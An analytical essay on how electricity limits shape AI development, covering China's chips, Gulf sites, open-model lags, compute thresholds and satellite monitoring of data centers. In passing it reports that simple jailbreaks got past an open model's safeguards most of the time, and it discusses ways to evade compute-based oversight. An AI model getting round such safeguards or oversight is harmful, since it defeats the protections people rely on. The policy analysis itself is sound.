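China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the US, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI, and Elon Musk expects China to end up with far more computing power than any other country. The Daily Star reports that Chinese companies also pay about 30 percent less for industrial electricity, but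 that China has so far been slower than the US to build data centers.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a good test of how much the extra electricity helps. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted its cooling units in satellite images. From the count they estimated how much heat the buildings could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales at the time to infer which chips it had probably installed.

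Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute when they published in November, and it is about 5 percent now that Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Horinger is still one of the largest AI data centers in China, and they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

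Horinger's operating buildings have 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Their compute works out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,200 at Colossus 2, so Huawei needs 2.5 times as much power for the same peak compute. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a similar ratio of 2.3 between a Huawei system and an Nvidia one.

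China could easily supply the extra electricity. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 3.2 GW of IT power, and China plans to add an average of 300 GW of generating capacity a year. But matching Colossus 2 this way would also take about 2 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, more than twice as many as the company had sold by the end of March 2026.

Huawei can't quickly make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*) estimate that it will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's longer report on the same research puts the totals at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so a year of Huawei's production would fill about 60 percent of Colossus 2. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout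 as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Fast memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects them to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then China should be making much more memory, and Huawei's weak processors will matter more. Chinese factories can't print denser chips without advanced lithography machines, which the US and its allies stop them from buying and China probably can't make before 2030.

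Chinese developers are building larger clusters anyway. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster. Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger, which will use the same 950DT chip, implies that 1 GW of IT power could run roughly 550,000 of these chips, equivalent to only about 275,000 H100s. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the 950DT chips in 2026.

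Huawei's software is another difficulty. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. There may have been progress since then. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

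By a rough calculation, China seems unlikely to overtake the US before the 2030s using only domestic chips, even if US data centers get no new power. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that grows 2.6 times in 2026, it will reach about 50 million, with perhaps 35 million in the US. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, Huawei would need two to three years to match the US total, even if that total stayed at 35 million. Production by other Chinese chipmakers would shorten the wait, but replacing old chips would lengthen it by more than doubling US compute by 2030 without any new power.

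### Foreign chips could change China's position sooner

China's spare electricity would become valuable much sooner if China could buy advanced chips. According to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, exporting 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China could use the chips to build some of the world's largest AI data centers. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the chips would provide as much computing power as two sites the size of Colossus 2. The chips would need around 6 GW of electricity, which would be hard to find quickly in the US but not in China.

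Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no caps limit how much advanced computing a customer can use remotely, and that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to find out, the US government would have to make providers identify their customers. A Chinese developer could therefore train a frontier model without using any of China's electricity if it found a willing provider.

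### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have energy, money and governments that can approve large projects quickly. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that American technology companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad and that both countries hope to attract it. The largest project is a 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. In June, Epoch expected that site to have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December and 2 million by the start of 2028.

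The Iran war and the Hormuz crisis of 2026 made these plans riskier. Data centers in the Gulf became deliberate targets, partly because the US military also used them, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). In June, speakers at a forum still said big companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). By September, the UAE was reportedly revising its plans (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). It now intends to replace the single campus with smaller, better protected sites across a wider area (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

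Developers can train one model across several sites, so the new design doesn't rule out frontier work in the UAE. It will probably cost more and take longer, which weakens the Gulf's main attraction for a company that wants power soon. The Gulf's capacity is also small compared with what US developers need. The whole Abu Dhabi project would cover about 8 percent of the capacity the US still has to add to reach 100 GW by 2030.

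### When a US power limit would move frontier work abroad

Whether American companies would move abroad depends partly on what limits their power supply at home. If the obstacle is slow grid approvals, local opposition or a legal cap, a country without it could offer power sooner. Moving would help much less with a shortage of gas turbines or transformers, because companies would be waiting for the same manufacturers wherever they built. Other rich countries are also slow to expand their grids. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years.

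The foreign site also needs chips. The US government can influence this because Nvidia, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips. If it allowed exports to friendly countries but not to China, a lasting electricity bottleneck in the US would push American companies toward regions such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Malaysia already has one large site, DayOne Nusajaya, which Epoch estimated at 280,000 H100-equivalents in January, more than three times Horinger's current size. If the government restricted exports to friendly countries too, the chips would stay in the US and companies would have to compete for the power available there.

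American companies would probably move inference abroad first. A data center that answers customers' questions can be anywhere with a good connection, while a company training its next model has more reason to worry about theft, war or a foreign government taking control of the site. Companies would move frontier training too only if waiting for power at home were worse than those risks. That is plausible if the limit on power lasts several years, but not if the delay is a few months.

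## Would efficiency gains spread dangerous capabilities faster?

A company that can't find more power at home or abroad can still try to do more with the power it has. The worry is that if scarce electricity pushes the leading developers to put more effort into efficiency, they may find methods that let someone with a small data center do what once took a gigawatt. The shortage would then slow the leaders but help everyone behind them, including people who want to use AI for attacks.

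### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of greater efficiency, meaning better performance per dollar spent on training. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending produces a better model.

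Suppose an AI needs a certain level of performance to write working cyberattacks. As efficiency improves, the developer with the most compute reaches that level first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can reach it too. By then the largest developer has developed further abilities that nobody else has. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first and that these will then spread.

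A leading developer could use the time in between for defense, such as using its model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This doesn't work for every danger, since even a very good protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

A leader's advantage also shrinks if further progress stops being useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements mostly helped others catch up. In AI as a whole, the leaders have stayed ahead partly by increasing their spending faster than everyone else, which a power ceiling would make much harder.

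### How long a follower waits

A simple calculation shows how a ceiling would change the wait. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same algorithms. It matches today's frontier once its effective compute has grown tenfold:

wait in years = ln 10 / ln (yearly growth of effective compute)

In the earlier example, compute grows 3.3 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, so effective compute grows 9.9 times a year and the follower waits 1.0 year. If power stops growing for both companies, effective compute grows only 4.2 times a year and the follower waits 1.6 years. A third kind of actor also has a tenth of the leader's compute, but its hardware never grows or improves. It waits 2.1 years with or without the power ceiling, because it depends entirely on better algorithms.

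These figures assume that the ceiling doesn't change how fast algorithms improve. The table adds the two other cases from the earlier example.

| Case | Algorithmic gain per year | Wait if the follower's hardware grows like the leader's | Wait if its hardware never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 3× | 1.0 year | 2.1 years |
| Ceiling for everyone, algorithms improve as before | 3× | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
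| Ceiling for everyone, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.36× | 3.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Ceiling for everyone, algorithms improve at double the log rate | 9× | 0.9 years | 1.0 year |

Scarce electricity would therefore spread dangerous capabilities faster only if it made algorithms improve faster than they otherwise would. For a follower whose hardware is growing, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise about sevenfold a year, instead of threefold, to offset the effect of the electricity ceiling. For an actor with fixed hardware, any acceleration would shorten the wait for those capabilities.

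Some evidence suggests that scarcity encourages efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits DeepSeek, which has far less compute than its American rivals, with several algorithmic innovations, and suggests that small budgets push companies to try riskier ideas. But companies with a lot of compute developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Under a power ceiling, the leaders would keep their researchers and existing chips, so they would probably try harder to save compute, but with fewer experiments than they could have run without the ceiling.

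If the ceiling applies only to the leader, the follower still matches today's frontier after a year, because its own growth hasn't changed, but the leader has advanced less by then. After two years the follower is only five months behind, and after 2.7 years it has caught up. A cap on data centers in one country could have this effect if companies elsewhere had both power and chips, and China doesn't yet have both.

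### How far behind open models are

The best evidence on actual lags comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each major open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to match its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

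These gaps probably understate how far behind the followers are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

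The gap in cyber skills is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it in October using GLM-5.3, the model from the Chinese company Z.ai that wrote the Firefox attacks. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Barry and AISI use different tests, so October's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

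Open models also lack protections that closed ones have. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban users, but it loses both options when it publishes the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on the open models it tested barely hindered it.

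All these lags are shorter than the one year in the calculation, even though Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. At the growth rates used above, a three-month lag corresponds to a less than twofold gap in effective compute, and a six- to seven-month lag to a three- to fourfold gap. Followers must be making up much of the difference in compute in some other way.

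### Copying, secrecy and theft

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from a stronger one, is probably part of the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that this can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut compute threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about six months behind, close to the measured gap in cyber skills. If everyone's power supply stopped growing, the same follower would be ten months behind.

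Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers have used around 4 billion tokens to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its use of Claude. But much smaller models lose ability. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. A White House memorandum in April said that models built by unauthorized distillation do not match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1.

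A leader can make distillation harder by keeping its best model private. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks on its own. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it for this by having it practice cyber tasks. Restricting access gave defenders a few months, but followers can develop the same skills through their own training.

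Keeping algorithms secret would lengthen the lag more reliably. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and a follower learns each new method a year after the leader, the follower's tenfold disadvantage in compute becomes a thirtyfold disadvantage in effective compute. Its wait then grows from 1.0 to 1.5 years, or from 1.6 to 2.4 years under a ceiling for everyone. Leading companies already publish little about their methods, and a power shortage would give them another reason not to, since better algorithms would be one of the few remaining ways to get ahead.

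Secrets do leak, however. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, in some cases with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to prompt a competitor to try it. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own research.

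Theft could eliminate the lag. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A power ceiling would make theft more attractive to a government or company that couldn't get enough power to train its own model, and it wouldn't make the files harder to copy.

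Some advantages of scale would remain even if everyone knew the same methods. Algorithms that save more compute in larger training runs help the leading developers most. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain another advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which companies that only publish weights don't receive.

Someone with fixed hardware can run models that others have trained. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. That is about half the 2.1 years in the table, because other people had trained those models on much larger machines. Whether companies such as Z.ai publish their weights therefore matters more to individuals than how much compute those individuals can get.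 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on its safeguards. Such a company could wait six months or not publish at all, and either choice would change the lag more than most plausible power shortages would.

### What happens to rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. Compute thresholds fit the argument of Pilz and colleagues that the largest developers reach dangerous capabilities first, but they work less well for the developers that follow.

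If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in 2.1 years. This is the same calculation as for the actor with fixed hardware, so a power ceiling changes the result only if it changes the pace of algorithmic progress. That pace is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold gain per year, and at 60-fold the same tenfold drop would take less than seven months.

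Growth in compute currently causes the opposite problem, in which a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's limit within months. If power stopped growing, fewer new models would cross a threshold through sheer size, but those below it would keep getting more capable. Regulators would then have reason to worry less about covering harmless models and more about missing dangerous ones.

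Some leading models may already be below the American thresholds. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's statement in December that most of the models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including later stages of training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest ones could still have used more. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, recently put the figure for leading models at around 10²⁷.

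A site with about 15 MW of IT power could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, assuming Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power and chips running at a third of their peak speed. A limit on very large data centers would not prevent such a run.

Regulators could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, but then they would have to monitor more sites, including smaller ones. Barnett thinks compute limits would eventually become unworkable, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He argues that to hold AI back for more than a few months, a government would also have to restrict research into more efficient algorithms. That would be hard to enforce, and harder once AI could do the research. Lower limits also have costs for smaller companies, an objection Sacks made to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according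 to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after initial training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, so unlike a compute threshold, this limit wouldn't become outdated as algorithms improved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, which is how Z.ai appears to have improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills.

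Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations to train might need only 10²⁴ if the model used enough compute while running (inference). None of the compute thresholds the paper reviews creates obligations for inference, so developers could use this method to get around the rules. A power shortage would make that expensive on a large scale.

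## Power plants and grid connections as early warning of AI growth

A government can learn about the largest training runs before they start by watching construction sites. A gigawatt data center takes up hundreds of acres, draws as much power as a city and gives off nearly all of it as heat. Its construction usually shows up in satellite images and public records many months before the chips start running.

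### What becomes visible, and when

A developer needs land and usually a grid connection. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, runs a special study for any single site that would draw more than 75 MW. In October 2025, ERCOT's queue included 80 projects of more than 1 GW each, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Most projects in the queue were due to start by the second quarter of 2028, so a request can come more than two years before the planned start.

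Data centers normally need an air permit too, because their backup diesel generators pollute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the permit lists the number and size of the generators, which developers often choose to match the site's peak demand. Permit applications for gas turbines often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

The cooling equipment and the substation, which connects the site to the grid, come later. Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Even then, most of the site may be unfinished, because large campuses open one building at a time. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

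The table shows how much notice each step gave at two sites that started operating within a month of each other in autumn 2025. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Colossus 2*.

| Step | Notice before first operation, Stargate Abilene | Notice before first operation, Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Site announced or bought | 45 months | 7–8 months |
| First substation | About 3 years | – |
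| Land clearing | 16 months | 7–8 months |
| Application for gas turbines | 8 months | – |
| Cooling units in place | 3 months | 2 months |

### How Epoch estimates a site's size

Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public tracking of this kind. It has grown from 13 US sites in November 2025 to 99 sites worldwide. On December 3, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46 percent of global AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

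Its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. They look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead covers heat from sources other than the computers, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch predicts each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. For a Google site in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, Epoch estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in the site's permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

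Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

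Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. Epoch had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Estimates are less certain where documents are scarce, as at Huawei's Horinger site.

### What an observer could have known about Abilene

The Abilene site was public knowledge long before OpenAI was involved. CoinDesk (2021) reported in December of that year that Lancium, a Houston company, would build a campus there for bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive work. The campus would start at 200 MW and could grow to more than 1 GW. An observer would have known its location and possible size but been wrong about its purpose.

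Land clearing for the first two data center buildings began around the end of May 2024. On July 18, the developer Crusoe announced a 200 MW AI data center that would later expand to 1.2 GW, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024). The announcement made the site's purpose and full size public 14 months before the first building was running and about 27 months before the last ones were. OpenAI's role became public in January 2025, when it announced Stargate.

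The 2024 permits suggested a smaller site. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that the developers obtained minor permits that year, without public notice, for 62 backup generators and ten gas turbines that could supply 360 MW. They applied for 41 more turbines a year later. Equipment orders were a better guide. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, nearly 1 GW in total, although Crusoe didn't say where they would go.

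By early 2025 an observer could also have estimated when individual buildings would be ready. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) gives March 21, 2026 as the completion date for Building 3, which Epoch thinks began operating two months later. *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025) gives Crusoe's own, more optimistic schedule, in which the first two buildings would have power by mid-2025 and the other six would be complete by mid-2026. The second building was about six months late and the last two about four.

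On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) overestimated the Abilene site's operating capacity, putting it at 0.6 GW because four buildings looked finished. Five days later, an Oracle post implied that only two were running, and Epoch AI halved its estimate. A satellite image can show a finished building with its chillers in place, but not whether the servers have been installed.

### Epoch's forecasts for 2026

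In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The outcomes below combine its later timelines with the capacities it gave in late November 2026, using its typical ratio of facility power to IT power, 1.3.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | Above 1 GW by November |
| Colossus 2 | February | Passed between April and June |
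| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | About 0.8 GW in late November |
| Prometheus | May | About 0.9 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July | Passed between September and November |

At least four of the five forecasts were too early. Some of the error may come from revised estimates of the sites' size rather than from delays. For a warning system, early forecasts are better than late ones, because governments would have had a few more months than they expected. But the test covers only sites that Epoch already knew about.

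### False alarms from the connection queue

Connection requests come early, but most are poor evidence that anyone will build anything. Works in Progress reports that data centers' requests to connect to ERCOT's grid totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025, compared with a record demand of 85.9 GW for the whole system. By the middle of 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking more than 438 GW of requests from large users, nearly 90 percent of it for data centers. That is six to ten times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers.

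Developers often apply for grid connections before they have customers, and some apply in several places for the same project. According to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of the Texas grid operator's slides, 9.0 GW of large loads had approval to switch on in March 2026 and 3.9 GW were operating. These figures don't give a completion rate, because most of the requests were too recent for the projects to have been built.

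Past withdrawals don't give a reliable dropout rate for data centers either. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of US connection requests made since 2000, but that figure seems to cover mainly power plants. If the same share of the Texas data centers dropped out, about 110 GW would remain, more than the state's grid has ever supplied at once.

A request to connect to the grid is better evidence that a project will be built once the developer has to risk money on it. ERCOT now studies large projects in batches, and plans to tell developers in the first batch in spring 2027 how much power each project can have. By about June, those developers will have to post financial security and prove that they control their sites. The projects still on the list after that should be a much better guide to what Texas will build.

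In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the state's interconnection queue and warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they didn't disclose their owners and finances (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It paused new data center connections and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). If the state shared the results, analysts could remove duplicate requests and link projects to AI companies.

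Construction is stronger evidence than any request, but plans can still change after it starts. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW site. The total capacity may end up about the same, but an observer who had assigned all of it to OpenAI would have overestimated OpenAI's capacity and underestimated Microsoft's.

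### Sites that give little notice

xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, so an observer would have had around 40 chances to notice the work, fewer with bad weather. The difficulty is that four months is very little time for a government to find out what a company intends and decide what to do about it.

Colossus 2 was slower, but its power supply was easy to overlook. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025, enough to cool about 200 MW, but saw no substation or turbines there. The turbines were at a former power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where regulators had let xAI run them for up to a year without a permit. Here the cooling equipment was a better sign of the site's size than its grid connection.

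xAI's expansion was also visible in financial disclosures, because it rented turbines from Solaris, a listed company that publishes its orders. xAI accounted for about two-thirds of the 1,700 MW on order, and Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for it by the second quarter of 2027. Most turbine buyers wait well over a year for delivery, so manufacturers' order books could give earlier notice than permits do.

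Monitoring from outside can't show what a site's chips are doing, and Epoch often can't tell which company uses a site or how much of it. Power data also give no warning of progress from better software on existing chips, which could greatly speed up AI research without any new construction.

### Checking an international agreement

If the US and China agreed to limit large training runs, each could declare its big data centers, and the other could check the list against satellite images, utility records and turbine sales. A large site missing from the list would be a reason to ask for an inspection. Inspectors would still need access to the computers to learn whether a declared site was training a forbidden model.

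A complete shutdown would be easier to check, because idle chips use much less power and give off much less heat. Epoch already uses drone video and thermal images to help determine when a site is operating. Meters on the grid connection and any on-site generators would be more precise.

This kind of monitoring can miss smaller sites. ERCOT's special process starts at 75 MW, and Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing from its data. A 75 MW site could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, four times the legal threshold in California and New York. A 1 GW site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷. Both estimates assume Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power and chips running at a third of their peak speed. Power data are therefore suited to monitoring a limit set well above today's legal thresholds.

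The problem grows with time. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, a model that needs a 1 GW site today will need less than 75 MW after about 1.8 years. The same drop would take about four years if algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.36 a year, and almost eight if they stopped improving.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario, which AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan slows research on algorithms and requires research ideas to be public, while companies keep building data centers. An undeclared project would therefore need a large, visible site for longer than if algorithms kept improving at today's pace.

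Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether that is enough. One wrote that the plan largely discounts the chance that a small lab could build superintelligence without huge amounts of compute, and mostly agreed with that judgment, reasoning that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another worried that someone would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. This reader proposed restricting AI knowledge to cleared researchers, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's labs.

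A third reader objected that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Satellite images and power records would be of little help in detecting such a project, because it might need no more electricity than an ordinary office building.

Another commenter preferred to heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Inspectors would then have fewer large data centers to watch. But better algorithms would keep shrinking the smallest site capable of a dangerous training run, so inspectors would have to move from satellite images to tracking the chips themselves much sooner than under Plan A.

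## The case for granting power in exchange for safety obligations

A government can learn what AI developers are building by watching construction sites, but this doesn't make the developers more careful. It could ask for more because it controls several things a large data center needs, including federal land, environmental permits and part of the process for connecting to the grid. Some policy researchers propose giving developers these sooner if they accept duties such as protecting their models from theft, letting the government test them, or reporting on their training runs.

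### What speed is worth to a developer

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models the finances of a 100 MW data center in ten countries. For a US site, each year of delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the project's value over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. Much of the data is private, so the ranking of these costs is more reliable than the amounts.

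At the same rate, a year is worth about $5.5 billion to a 1 GW site. A government that could really save a developer a year could therefore ask for expensive security measures and still leave the company better off. The obligations would also have to be quick to meet, because a security review that delayed the opening by three months would cost about $1.8 billion, a third of the gain.

The most detailed proposal is *Special Compute Zones*, written in early 2025 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It calls for regions where companies could quickly build computing clusters of at least 5 GW, about three times the facility power of Colossus 2. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would have to defend their models against the most capable state-backed hackers.

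IFP argues that developers spend too little on security because they are racing each other. A company that protected itself against China's best hackers would fall behind one that didn't. If that spending also got the company power sooner, it would make commercial sense.

IFP lists existing federal standards that could serve as a starting point, such as those for defense contractors and for cloud services that handle sensitive data. It doesn't think they are enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to screen employees, track shipments of equipment and attack the data centers to find weaknesses.

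This is a good argument for security, where the company and the government both want to prevent theft. It is weaker for testing and reporting, which could delay a release or lead to an embarrassing disclosure. A developer would accept those duties only if it valued the electricity more than the freedom it gave up.

### Keeping frontier work under domestic law

Supporters also argue that a country can't oversee AI that companies build elsewhere. An earlier IFP piece warns that if companies train the most powerful models abroad, the US will probably lose meaningful oversight of how they develop them. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues add that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has already spent billions on a site in its territory.

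Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) argues for increasing the electricity supply. It estimates that AI in the US would need at least 50 GW by 2028, including 20 to 25 GW for training frontier models. Building a gigawatt-scale site could take up to two years, so developers would need permits by 2026. Anthropic proposed leasing federal land, which would avoid state and local zoning, and reviewing the environmental effects of data centers as a group rather than project by project. Anthropic would benefit directly because it is one of the companies competing for this power.

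The country will probably reach 50 GW of AI capacity without a special bargain. It already has roughly 30 to 40 GW, and even growth of 50 percent a year would take it past 50 GW in 2027. Very large single sites are harder to provide. Anthropic expected to use 5 GW for one training run in 2028, while Epoch AI expects the largest site that year to have about 2.3 GW of IT power. A government therefore has most to offer the companies building multi-gigawatt campuses, and those companies are also the most likely to train frontier models.

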